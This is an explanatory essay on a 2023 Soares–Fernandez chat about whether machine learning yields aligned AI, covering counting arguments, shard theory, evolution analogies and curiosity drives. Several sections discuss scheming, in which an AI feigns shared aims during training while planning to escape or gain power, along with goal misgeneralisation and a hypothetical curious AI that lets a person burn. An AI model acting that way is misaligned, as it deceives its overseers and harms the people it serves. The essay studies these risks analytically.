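# Ronny Fernandez and Nate Soares on what minds machine learning will produce

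## What was the conversation about, and why did it take place?

In December 2023 LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running debate about the risks of AI, published the lightly edited logs of a chat between Nate Soares and Ronny Fernandez. They discussed what kind of mind machine learning is likely to produce. People who worry about advanced AI call a system *aligned* if it pursues what humans would want it to pursue, and they call the task of building one the alignment problem. Soares and Fernandez talked about how much of that problem might solve itself. They considered whether a system that learns to do its job well will also pick up decent goals, and what it will want if it doesn't. This account relies on the passages of the chat that readers quoted and on the comments beneath it, where both men seem to have joined in.

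### What training does, and what it leaves open

Engineers build a modern AI system by training a neural network, rather than by writing down the rules by which the system acts. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers that turns an input into an output by arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the numbers. The researcher Ege Erdil used the board game Go as an example in an earlier published conversation with Fernandez.

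Suppose a network takes in a Go position and puts out one number, an estimate of the chance that Black will win. At first the network's numbers are random and the estimates are worthless. After each game a program compares the estimates with the result (1 if Black won, 0 if not) and takes the squared difference as the error. For every number in the network it then works out how steeply the error would rise or fall if that number changed slightly, and it moves the number a little way downhill:

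new number = old number − step size × slope of the error

This method is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the full list of slopes. Engineers usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples, so the common form is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. After enough steps, the network's estimates become good, and a program that picks moves with high estimates plays well. AlphaGo, which DeepMind used to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a network of this kind, a second network that proposed moves, and a search through possible continuations.

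Erdil pointed out that DeepMind had scored AlphaGo only on whether it won. When the program is far ahead, nearly every move still wins, so its estimates barely differ between an effective move and a pointless one, and it makes moves that look random. A student who wants to know what a human should play in that position gets bad advice, even though the program has made no mistake by the standard of its training. Erdil also observed that AlphaGo cannot handle positions that would never occur in real play, because training never rewarded it for getting them right. A low training error does not determine how a system generalises, meaning how it behaves in situations unlike those in its training.

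Alignment by default is the hope that an AI trained only to perform well, with no special effort to give it good goals, will have good goals anyway. In the strictest version, which Soares described in a comment under the chat, one takes any model that performs well on some task, makes no attempt to align it, and hopes. He added that this could work if the human-like way of doing the task were almost the only way of doing it. The equivalent in Go would be training a program only to play well and getting a good teacher as well. Something like this does happen in close games, where professionals have learned a good deal from programs that nobody built to teach, but it fails in lopsided games.

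Other writers use "by default" more loosely. This matters for what the two men were agreeing to, because someone can find the looser claims plausible and still give the strict version almost no chance. The essay *Alignment By Default* is about what happens if deep learning keeps improving with more data and computing power while researchers keep whatever designs seem to work. It puts the chance of aligned AI on that path at about 10%, and its case depends partly on whether a powerful enough network would learn human values simply by finding patterns in data. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Rohin Shah summarised four conversations with researchers, himself among them, who were optimistic that safety would come "by default". They were including cases where ordinary machine-learning researchers see evidence of a problem and fix it, which is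 very different from making no attempt at all. More recently, the blogger agarriga argued in *Alignment will happen by default*, from experience with language models, that AI systems are in practice coming to do what their users intend, but developers deliberately train those models to behave well.

### Soares, and two meanings of "alien"

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. After the chat, he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He discussed the book in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, where he argued that developers grow their systems rather than craft them, which makes the results unpredictable and hard to control. He also called for an international ban on research toward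 superintelligence.

Soares's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), published the year before the chat, helps explain his pessimism, which could be mistaken for a fear of strangeness. In it he gives rough odds for how good the future would be depending on who shapes it. Below are his odds for two cases, converted to percentages. In the first, an alien species has superintelligent AI at its service. In the second, humans build and deploy a superintelligence without aligning it to what they would ideally want.

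| How the future turns out | Aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned AI built by humans |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1% | near 0 |
| Weak utopia | 1% | near 0 |
| Pretty good | 43% | near 0 |
| Middling, with conscious experience | 22% | 10% |
| Middling, almost without conscious experience | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | 5% | near 0 |
| Strong dystopia | near 0 | near 0 |

Soares warned that the figures were off the cuff and did not come from a quantitative model, so the exact values carry little weight, but the contrast between the columns is large enough to hold despite a good deal of error. Creatures from another planet would be alien in the everyday sense, with unfamiliar bodies, customs and perhaps emotions, yet Soares gave them nearly even odds of making a future that is pretty good or better by human lights. The AI in the right-hand column is alien in the sense that the future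 it makes contains next to nothing humans would value, and most likely nobody is there to experience it. On his view, a system that chats in fluent English and seems quite familiar could still belong in that column.

So whether Soares is right that machine learning will produce minds unlike ours depends on what those minds would do with a great deal of power. Signs that they are a bit odd don't support him much, and he could still be right if they are pleasant to talk to.

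### Fernandez before the chat

Fernandez had been talking to AI researchers about these questions for years. He took part in a conversation with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, for the research project AI Impacts, one of the four that Shah summarised. In April 2023 he appeared with Divia Eden on a podcast, *Divia Eden and Ronny Fernandez on the orthogonality thesis*. The strong form of that thesis holds that a mind of any intelligence can have any goal, and that giving it a particular goal adds no complication beyond that of specifying the goal. In more than two and a half hours, the pair discussed, among other things, whether smaller parts with primitive desires of their own would shape the final goals of the mind they make up. A similar question later drew Fernandez towards Pope's ideas.

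Fernandez's earlier views are clearest in his conversation with Erdil. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* prompted that conversation. In the essay, Katja Grace listed gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity or gradually take control of the future. Fernandez liked the essay and Erdil did not, even though Fernandez was the more worried of the two. He counted himself among people who think that if anyone builds human-level AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe is 60 or 70%, "maybe even higher, if I'm being honest".

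Grace's comparison with faces had impressed Fernandez. It is very hard to write down what makes an image a human face, yet networks learn to draw convincing faces, so the complexity of human values alone is a weak reason to expect that machine learning will get them badly wrong. Erdil answered that mistakes with faces do little harm because engineers see the bad image and correct the network, whereas a single mistake by a very powerful system might leave no chance to correct anything. Fernandez drew a narrower objection to the comparison from this. People judge faces almost perfectly, but they are poor judges of whether a plan or a possible world is good, so some bad worlds will look fine to every human evaluator. He told Erdil he would feel fairly happy if a network could learn to recognise good worlds as well as existing networks recognise faces.

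In that conversation, Fernandez also quoted Soares's reply to Grace on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally face-like image looks human". The point is that a network can tell ordinary faces from other pictures, but if a program searches for the image that the network scores highest, the resulting image tends to exploit some flaw in the network and need not look like a face to anyone. Fernandez thought the reply "pretty much killed" the comparison.

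He also thought the most likely future was one in which many AI systems with different goals would strike bargains until they acted as one. The goal they settled on would "kind of rhyme with human goals" without being much like them. He expected the outcome to be horrible, though perhaps slightly more charming than a dead universe. His view is close to Soares's on the second meaning of "alien", though he was slightly more open to some trace of human value surviving.

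### An interpreter for the optimists

Soares wanted to understand the arguments of Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two researchers who think the danger is much smaller than he does. They had recently made their case in the essay "AI is easy to control". Pope is also, with Alex Turner, a leading proponent of shard theory, the view that values are many context-dependent influences on decisions, formed by past reward. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (June 2023), Pope compared two ways of copying a painting. A machine that matches only the look of the original will miss whatever nobody told it to match, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Someone who repeats the process that produced the painting will at least partly reproduce those features too, including ones nobody thought to ask for. Pope considered the point especially useful for deep learning,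 where engineers can train a network towards anything they can express as a measurable error.

According to the introduction to the logs, somebody had suggested that Fernandez might understand Pope and Belrose's arguments and be able to translate them for Soares, and Soares invited him to chat. From this alone, a reader would expect Fernandez to speak for the optimists and Soares to attack them.

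A commenter who appears to be Fernandez wrote that he had not thought they were discussing the optimists' essay, and doubted that Soares had thought so either. He thought they were discussing why he had changed his mind "a fair bit" after talking to Pope. Another reader's summary was that both men thought alignment by default highly unlikely and spent most of the conversation establishing this. According to that summary, Fernandez's remaining hope was that developers would use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to reward a system for many of the things they want it to do. After talking to Pope, he sometimes thought this might reproduce human values accurately enough. The summary is a paraphrase by one somewhat impatient reader, but it fits the comment about Pope. It suggests that the two men still disagreed about what happens when people try to make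 the system good.

Some readers objected to the arrangement. One, who found the essay very well written, asked why Soares had not just read it and talked to its authors. Another said they had done much the same as Soares. This reader had read the essay, struggled with it several times, and could not have passed an "ideological Turing test" on it, which means stating a view so well that its holders would accept the statement as their own. Talking to friends had helped more. A third, who found Pope and Belrose very clear, wondered whether finding them difficult was a way to avoid hearing a valid criticism. The second reader rejected this suggestion. It also does not fit one commenter, who found Pope's writing hard and Belrose's easy but agreed slightly more with Pope.

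The most useful reply concerned ways of thinking rather than quality of writing. One commenter said that understanding a very different view can take hours or days of repeatedly guessing what its holder means and checking the guess, and that a friend who has already put the ideas in more familiar terms saves much of that work. Another gave the example that Pope treated context-dependent influences on decisions as basic, while the commenter had absorbed from Yudkowsky the idea that values resemble a utility function, a single ranking of all possible outcomes. Readers who start from different pictures can take different claims from the same paragraph.

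Discussing a theory through an interpreter can introduce errors. One passage in the chat logs described people as building their values up around shards, and a reader pointed out that in shard theory the shards are the values. Pope would presumably have caught that at once. But if the topic was Fernandez's change of mind, only Fernandez could explain it, and reading the essay would have been no substitute.

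The format of the chat also affects how much a reader can rely on any single line. Soares had earlier moderated the Discord conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which MIRI published with little editing beyond typos, a few confusing sentences and paragraph breaks. The chat with Fernandez is the same kind of text. One reader remarked that two people writing to each other leave out caveats and take shared assumptions for granted, which shows their hunches but makes the text frustrating to respond to.

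The published logs have five parts, in this order:

1. "The basic (counting) argument", that many more possible minds do well in training than share human values, so that training will probably find one that does not.
2. "Evolution / Reflection Process is Path Dependent", on whether the values a mind ends up with depend on the route it took to them, both in its origins and in its later revision of its own values.
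3. "Summary and discussion of training an agent in a simulation".
4. "Alignment problem probably fixable, but likely won't be fixed".
5. "Discussing whether this argument about training can be formalized", which returns to the opening argument and asks whether anyone could state it with mathematical precision.

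## Does the number of possible minds make human-like goals unlikely?

Soares and Fernandez began with the counting argument, which is easiest to follow for ordinary computer programs. Fernandez said in the chat that he could still make the argument for a search over Python programs, but by Soares's account he was much less sure about neural networks.

### Programs drawn at random

Suppose a computer writes programs at random, one bit at a time, until one performs well on some task. The argument then has four steps.

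1. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so a particular string of L bits turns up with a chance of ½ multiplied by itself L times, or 2^-L. For 3 bits that is 1 in 8, and for 20 bits it is about 1 in a million.
2. The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to specify it in a given language. If human values have a description length of L bits in Python, a random program has them as its goal with a chance of about 2^-L.
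3. A program can do the task well with any of a huge number of goals, so discarding the programs that do badly hardly improves the odds.
4. Human values are complicated, so L is large and the chance is tiny.

Fernandez said he used to think the chances of alignment by default were "like 2^-10000:1". As a decimal, 2^-10000 starts with about 3,000 zeros after the point. Soares took him to mean that human values need about 10,000 bits.

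Unlike this kind of random draw, gradient descent reaches some solutions easily and others practically never. Its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is called inductive bias. The Python version of the argument weights each program by its length, but a version for networks has to weight each possible network by how easily gradient descent reaches it. Soares wanted to find out whether he and Fernandez disagreed about how much difference this makes.

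He guessed that even among networks, the chance of alignment by default was less than 2^-100. He first typed "100:1", which he later called a typo. He said he could see at least 33 or so "knobs", each with at least 10 settings, that would all have to be right before an AI did something valuable with the stars. Thirty-three such knobs have at least 10^33 combinations, or about 2^110, which is consistent with his guess.

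The multiplication is valid only if the knobs are independent and no setting is more likely than another. If a single cause set 30 of the 33 together, only four independent choices would remain, and the odds would be 1 in 10,000. Soares named a possible correlation between the knobs as one reason not to take 2^-100 as his real estimate.

### What the training data already specify

Soares also thought the relevant number was how many bits it takes to specify human values given the training observations. Fernandez's 10,000 bits instead measure how much one must add to Python's standard library, the ready-made code that comes with the language, to specify those values. The training observations matter because they shape the network and may contain a great deal about what people want.

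The numbers below are invented to show how much this matters. They assume that human values take 10,000 bits from scratch.

| Bits the training data supply | Bits still open | Chance of getting them all right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2^-10000 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 2^-100, about 1 in 10^30 |
| 9,990 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 9,998 | 2 | 1 in 4 |

So the complexity of human values doesn't by itself make an AI unlikely to have them. Someone could accept the 10,000-bit figure and still be fairly hopeful, if they thought a network trained on much of what people have written needed only a few more bits to end up with human values.

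A short description isn't enough either, because the same data also shorten the descriptions of other goals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after training it takes 12 more bits to specify human values and 7 more to specify "whatever makes people give a high rating". The second goal then gets 2^5, or 32, times the weight of the first. A good outcome is likely only if the description of human values is short compared with that of every other goal that does equally well in training.

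### Odds that nobody would bet at

One commenter, probably Richard Ngo, found the exchange of exponents "straightforwardly insane". Ngo had debated Yudkowsky in the Discord conversations that Soares moderated. The commenter mentioned having written posts on "meta-rationality", and Ngo (2022) used that term in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* for the problem of making decisions with several worldviews that may be incompatible.

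The commenter pointed out that Fernandez must have moved thousands of orders of magnitude away from a probability of 2^-10000, which should essentially never happen to someone who reasons with probabilities. Moving from there to even 2^-100 requires evidence that is 2^9900 times more likely if alignment by default works than if it doesn't, and a conversation with Quintin Pope could not provide that. Yet Fernandez then made another claim of the same form. The commenter saw a much milder case of the same mistake in people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 90%.

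Soares replied that his betting odds were nowhere near 2^-100, and that he seriously doubted Fernandez's had ever been near 2^-10000. He said the figures followed from a naive model, and gave several reasons why reality might differ from it. For example, he said people will make some attempt at alignment, which changes the situation completely. He also thought the chance that he was wrong about the biases of gradient descent was far greater than 2^-100.

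A short calculation shows why such doubts matter so much. Let e be the chance that the model is wrong, and q the chance of a good result if it is. Then

overall chance = (1 − e) × 2^-10000 + e × q

With made-up values of 1% for e and 10% for q, the second term is 1 in 1,000 and the first is negligible. Even if e is one in a million, the overall chance is 1 in 10 million, about 3,000 orders of magnitude larger than 2^-10000. Using 100 bits instead of 10,000 makes no visible difference. The overall chance depends almost entirely on e and q, neither of which can be found by counting bits.

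This also explains how Fernandez could change his mind "a fair bit" without extremely strong evidence. If talking to Pope had raised his e from 1% to 30%, his overall chance would have gone from 0.1% to 3%, even if he had kept the model's probability at 2^-10000. *Meta-rationality and frames*, the introduction to a series of posts on the subject, treats assigning probabilities as a skill that people use mainly inside one way of thinking, or frame, at a time. A probability can be correct inside a frame and still be a very poor guide to action.

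The commenter wasn't fully satisfied. They said they would have sympathised if Fernandez had spoken of one half-baked heuristic, but they objected to people calling such heuristics "models" and then giving them far too much weight in decisions. The original objection probably misdescribed what Fernandez believed, and a commenter who appears to be Fernandez said so with some irritation. But it was right that the exponents should carry little weight, because they make the case sound thousands of orders of magnitude stronger than anyone thinks it is.

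### Can anyone make the argument precise, or test it?

At the end of the chat, Fernandez and Soares asked whether anyone could formalise the argument. One of them, probably Soares, said in a passage quoted by a reader that this seemed hard, because the basic argument was just that a model can do well in training in many ways. He also asked what formality added even in the Python case.

Each Python program can be weighted by its length. A network also has a natural weight, which is the share of training runs that produce it when the starting numbers and the order of the examples vary. The argument requires calculating that share and identifying the network's goals. But nobody can calculate the share for a large network without doing the training, and nobody can reliably tell from the finished numbers which goals the network has.

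One reader proposed replacing the theory with an experiment in which engineers train a number of models and see whether they generalise alike. How much the models differ would show whether there are many ways of doing well in training or only a few.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models with five random starting points and three random orders of the training data, then compared models that otherwise had the same settings. Neither kind of randomness affected accuracy on data like the training data. On unfamiliar data, accuracy varied by at least 10% in the largest group of models and by more than 90% in the most extreme case. The starting point and the data order mattered about equally.

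This is good evidence for step 3 of the argument as it applies to networks. The models had the same design and data, but some behaved differently in unfamiliar situations purely by chance, and their scores on familiar ones were too similar to tell them apart. However, the experiment measured accuracy, which is very different from goals, and it doesn't show that good generalisation is rare.

In any case, repeated training can't show that the chance of success is as low as Soares's number. If someone trained a thousand models and every one turned out badly, that would only put the chance below roughly 0.3%. Agreement between models wouldn't show that they had learned the intended goal either, because they might all share the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin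 was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. The report's term for this is goal misgeneralisation, where a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. A hundred such agents could all go to the old spot and pass the reader's test for similarity.

### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope, the two researchers Soares had been trying to understand, published the best-known attack on counting arguments two months after the chat. Their paper, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), responds to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to escape or gain power. Carlsmith set out the argument that an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have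 almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well until it can escape. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one. Soares's worry is broader, because an AI can have bad goals without deceiving anyone, but it relies on similar reasoning.

Belrose and Pope built a parallel argument that gradient descent should find networks that overfit, a conclusion everyone knows is false. A network *overfits* when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. According to the argument, a network must compute a fairly specific function (a rule that assigns an output to every input) to generalise, but an overfitting network can do anything on inputs it hasn't seen, so there are "more" networks that overfit.

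They worked this out for a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right. A function picked uniformly at random from those has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular unseen problem right. The share that gets more than half of the unseen problems right was too small for their software to compute. Yet real networks trained on this task generalise. Wider networks, which can represent more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones, although the parody predicts the opposite.

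Networks can represent the bad functions, though a defender might deny it. Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that many such solutions exist and that gradient descent misses them. Goldstein's group added a term to the training error that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new data, and they tended to lie close to the networks that ordinary training finds. In one illustration, ordinary training passed through a region full of networks with test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%, and ended at one with 98.5%.

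Belrose and Pope think both arguments go wrong by using the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If every position in which a die could come to rest were equally likely, dice would often stand on a corner. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, uses the old puzzle of drawing a random chord across a circle, which has no correct answer until someone says how the chord is drawn. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the edge, 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. The essay accepts that ignorance should leave people uncertain about an AI's goals, and it doesn't reject every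 counting argument.

Belrose and Pope expected some readers to say that indifference works for goals even if it fails for behaviour, because goals come first and explain behaviour. On this view, an AI has a "goal slot", and one could change the goal in it without changing the machinery that pursues it. They thought training was unlikely to produce such a slot, since keeping machinery ready for every possible goal would take a lot of resources. They also held that a goal is just a convenient summary of behaviour, so there is no separate list of goals to count. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

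That figure is much too confident for the argument behind it, because refuting a reason to expect something doesn't show that it won't happen. Carlsmith seems to have made this point in a reply, arguing that someone who knew the philosophical problems with indifference, but had never seen a network trained, should still have given overfitting a substantial probability. Belrose and Pope did offer some positive evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But they stated this evidence very briefly and left the details for a later post.

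### Hubinger's reply, and what survives it

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments about deception himself, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. His example was a set of data points that lie on a straight line. Countless programs compute that line, because one can add comments or other useless bits to the simplest one forever. It is therefore a mistake to count only one way to learn the line against countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

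Suppose every program is exactly 1,000 bits long. If the line takes 100 bits to specify, the other 900 are free, so 2^900 programs compute it. If it takes 600 bits to memorise the points and specify some behaviour elsewhere, 400 bits are free, so 2^400 programs compute each such function. The line then has 2^500 times as many programs as any one of those functions. Its share of all programs is 2^900 ÷ 2^1000, or 2^-100, which is the 2^-L rule from the start of the argument. Counted this way, programs that generalise are common, and the parody fails.

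Something similar may hold for networks. Many different settings of a network's numerical parameters produce the same behaviour. On one widely discussed account, a simple function leaves more of the parameters free to vary, so it takes up a larger region of the space that gradient descent explores, and training is more likely to end there.

Hubinger said that his own arguments had always been about parameters or programs, and he agreed that counting functions doesn't work. One critic doubted this, because Hubinger had said in an earlier talk that there was only one model of a certain well-behaved type, which makes no sense as a count of parameters. Hubinger answered that the talk was a high-level explanation. He also granted that nobody understands the parameters of real networks well enough to do the count, and that he had no conclusive proof that deception is likely. One of the essay's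 authors replied that a correct calculation would use the actual distribution of starting parameters, so it would no longer be a counting argument.

That last dispute is partly about words. Once the possibilities have unequal weights, their number proves little, and the conclusion depends on what sets the weights. Soares had already accepted this in 2023, when he weighted networks by how easily gradient descent reaches them and measured description length against the training data, so the parody doesn't refute his position. It does undermine his argument from the 33 knobs, because the poisoned networks show that ordinary training can avoid an enormous number of bad settings. He needs a reason other than the number of possible settings to think that gradient descent has no strong tendency towards the settings people would want.

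The optimists also need a reason for their view. Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want, since otherwise nobody would pay for it. A commenter objected that the bias almost certainly has nothing to do with what humans want as such. Engineers have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise, and when it goes wrong they add more varied data and try again. The coin agent fits this account. According to another commenter, the agent learned to go for the coin once a couple of percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. The agent had originally learned a simple rule that happened to fit the data, rather than a bizarre goal from an astronomically long list, and a little more data removed that rule.

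Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, still thought the argument had force for more capable systems. An AI that understands its situation can score well in training whatever its goal, because giving the right answers helps it survive and pursue that goal later. More ordinary training data then can't separate good goals from bad ones, since they all lead to the same answers. Byrnes accepted that the coin agent was nowhere near capable of this, and he wasn't sure it was a good way to think about current language models. If such scheming were ruled out for other reasons, he said, he would agree that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

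## Would an AI's values develop as human values did?

Counting possible minds doesn't show which ones gradient descent favours, so it helps to look at how an earlier learning process produced values. The second part of the chat discussed evolution, the only process known to have produced minds that can do science and argue about ethics. Natural selection favours genes that raise *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the number of copies of an animal's genes that reach later generations through its own offspring and its relatives'. If evolution has anything like an objective, this is it, yet people hardly ever pursue it. They want food, sex, friends and music, and many use contraception. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual argument that alignment doesn't happen by default, because in the one case we have, the intelligent creature didn't end up with the objective of the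 process that made it.

Soares drew this lesson from human evolution in an earlier essay. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about genes. Their descendants eventually could, but still wanted food and sex for their own sake. By analogy, a weak AI might do what its developers want because doing so happens to satisfy its crude drives, and stop once it has better ways to satisfy them. Soares calls the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't a "sharp left turn".

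Jacob Cannell drew the opposite conclusion from the same history in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Measured by reproduction, human intelligence has been an enormous success. Cannell argued that if intelligence often turned species against their own reproduction, there should be traces of clever species that suddenly died out, such as ruined cities built by ancient elephants. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because there is no sign that any other species came close to building cities. The size of the human population is better evidence, but it only shows that what people want has so far led to plenty of children. Similarly, an AI whose wants merely happen to benefit people is safe only as long as acting on them continues to benefit people.

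### Pope's objection

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that the comparison itself is a mistake, because evolution involves two learning processes, one inside the other. The outer process changes the genome slightly once a generation. The inner one is the learning that each brain does during its life. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the inner process takes

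2 × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion steps

for every step of the outer one. In most animals death then wipes out everything the brain has learned. Humans found a way round this by passing some of it on through culture. Pope calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks this explains the sudden leap in human abilities, and that AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to release, since they put most of their computing power into one large training run.

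The two levels also explain why people don't care about genetic fitness. A brain learns from pleasure, pain and its own failed predictions, none of which refers to fitness. Evolution also doesn't correct the brain of someone who learns a habit that is bad for their genes, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the network that acts. Pope compared evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure from which other carmakers can learn almost nothing.

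He also denied that modern life shows what happens when a trained system meets unfamiliar situations. People who use contraception learned their values with new brains in modern surroundings, not on the savannah, so comparing them with their ancestors means comparing two training runs. Pope has said much the same about ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's examples of a desire that evolution didn't select for. People like ice cream because eating it rewards them, and a developer who doesn't want an AI to acquire a similar taste can choose not to reward the behavior that would produce it.

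This is a good reply to anyone who treats human history as a forecast. The gap between human aims and genetic fitness is weak evidence of how far an AI's aims will differ from its developers'. But Pope's own account supports a narrower lesson, that a learner comes to care about things connected with the signals it learns from, whatever purpose those signals were meant to serve. Developers have no signal that measures human values directly, so they must use substitutes such as people's ratings. The agent that ignored the coin made its mistake within a single training run, so the danger of bad generalisation doesn't depend on evolution.

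### Shard theory's alternative

Pope thinks human learning within a lifetime is a much better guide than evolution, although he added that this is a very low bar. Shard theory is his and Turner's account of that learning. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates when they see a friend smile. The brain then works out which thoughts led to the reward, perhaps the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke, and makes similar thoughts more likely in future. After many such events the person has a "friendship" shard, which influences their decisions when a friend is around but may have little effect when they are doing their taxes alone.

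In the chat, Soares understood shard theorists to be arguing that the shards around which humans build their values are "very proximal to minds". He seems to have meant that the raw materials of human values are close to what any mind would have, so an AI would probably acquire them too.

On Soares's reading, an AI could start with the same materials as a human and still build different values from them. If the shards are themselves the values, as the reader's correction holds, then the choice of early rewards becomes more important, because those rewards determine what an AI values before it has thought about the matter. But shards can conflict, and a mind that notices the conflict may revise them, so the correction answers only part of Soares's worry.

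### Wings and curiosity

How many of those rewards would any capable mind need, and how many are peculiar to humans? A reader quoted one of the two men, probably Soares, as saying that no amount of arguing that every flying device must flap its wings would affect aeroplane designs.

A bird's wings hold it up, push it forward and steer it. Aircraft designers made progress when they separated these jobs, using fixed wings for lift, an engine for thrust and movable surfaces for steering. A theory based on every flying animal would have wrongly predicted that aeroplanes would flap their wings. But flight does require both aeroplanes and birds to push air downwards hard enough to support their weight, and flapping is how animals do this with muscles.

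The analogy is a warning against one kind of argument, and it doesn't show that minds have nothing in common. The reader who quoted the remark made this point with a parody, in which someone argues that every thinking device must reflect on its thoughts, and this has no effect on mind designs either. The parody has the same form as the remark, but the claim about reflection may well be true. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that sharks and dolphins look remarkably alike despite having very different ancestors. The essay argues that different minds can likewise arrive at the same concepts under similar pressures, but that this agreement can still break down if the design or the training changes.

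In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares considers whether minds in general would develop kindness or whether it is peculiar to how humans developed. He describes the hope that a young mind growing up among others, rewarded for playing nicely and penalized for crossing them, would commonly make kindness one of its core goals, but he doesn't share it. Any mind in that position would have good reason to predict what others want and to cooperate when that benefits it. Whether it would also care about them is a separate question, as the example of curiosity shows.

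Curiosity looks like a strong candidate for something every mind needs. A commenter under the chat, almost certainly Steven Byrnes (he calls himself Steve in one of his examples), expected an AI to have it even if engineers found their design by a blind search like evolution's, because curiosity is useful, simple to implement and present in animals much simpler than humans. He thought engineers would instead write the reward by hand and include curiosity because their systems learn badly without it. In a later discussion under his essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes again listed a curiosity drive among the ideas the field should cover.

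A common way to write the reward is

total reward = task reward + c × surprise

where surprise is the error in the agent's prediction of what it will see next, and c sets how much surprise counts. This helps in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores a point. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* (2018), an agent with a reward for novelty discovered 11 levels of a game, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The same researchers put a curious agent in a maze with a television that showed random channels. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so the reward never ran out, and it sometimes just stayed there watching.

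Byrnes objected that parts of the chat seemed to treat a curious AI as good news. He argued that curiosity is essential for ability but bad for alignment, because an AI might satisfy its own curiosity at the expense of things people value. Another commenter disagreed, giving the example of an AI that must save someone from a burning house, where curiosity would help it consider every option. Byrnes answered that his concern was whether the AI would try to save the person, not whether it would succeed. He said an AI that cared about the person but was also curious about how people behave when they are on fire might feel torn.

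Suppose the AI has come to value exactly what the formula rewards. To use invented numbers, rescuing Steve is worth 10 and involves no surprise, while watching him has a surprise of 4 and no other value. If c is 1, watching is worth only 4 and the AI rescues him, but if c is 3, watching is worth 12 and the AI lets him burn. An AI with a high c could also lose interest in human happiness once it had learned how happy people behave. Byrnes cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared this to scientists who have raised colonies of contented rats, learned what happens, and gone back to less pleasant experiments.

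None of this applies to curiosity as a means to an end. Byrnes said he had read mind-numbingly boring books because they would help him do something he wanted to do, even though curiosity was pushing him away from the book the whole time. An AI that wanted Steve to live would look for a fire hose for the same sort of reason. The other commenter worried that an AI without a curiosity drive wouldn't notice when its plan needed changing. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs a built-in desire to protect its queen. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, learned without one when the queen was worth protecting, from the results of games.

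He thought an AI probably needs the drive early in training, when it doesn't know enough to see what information is good for, and that developers could plausibly turn it off later. Shard theory suggests a problem with this plan: if years of reward for novelty have already made an AI value novelty, removing the term from the reward formula stops further reward but doesn't remove the value. So even if curiosity is more like lift than flapping, that may not be reassuring, because a drive that humans and AI systems share can make the AI worse for humans.

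### Where reflection leads

People also revise the values they grow up with, and Soares and Fernandez discussed whether the values they end up with depend on how they go about it. Soares has illustrated how they could with an example that fits shard theory. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could still order a bombing that killed as many. Someone who notices this may decide that distant people matter as much as those in front of them. They could instead decide that the horror of killing face to face is mere squeamishness, and that they should care as little about nearby people as they do about distant ones.

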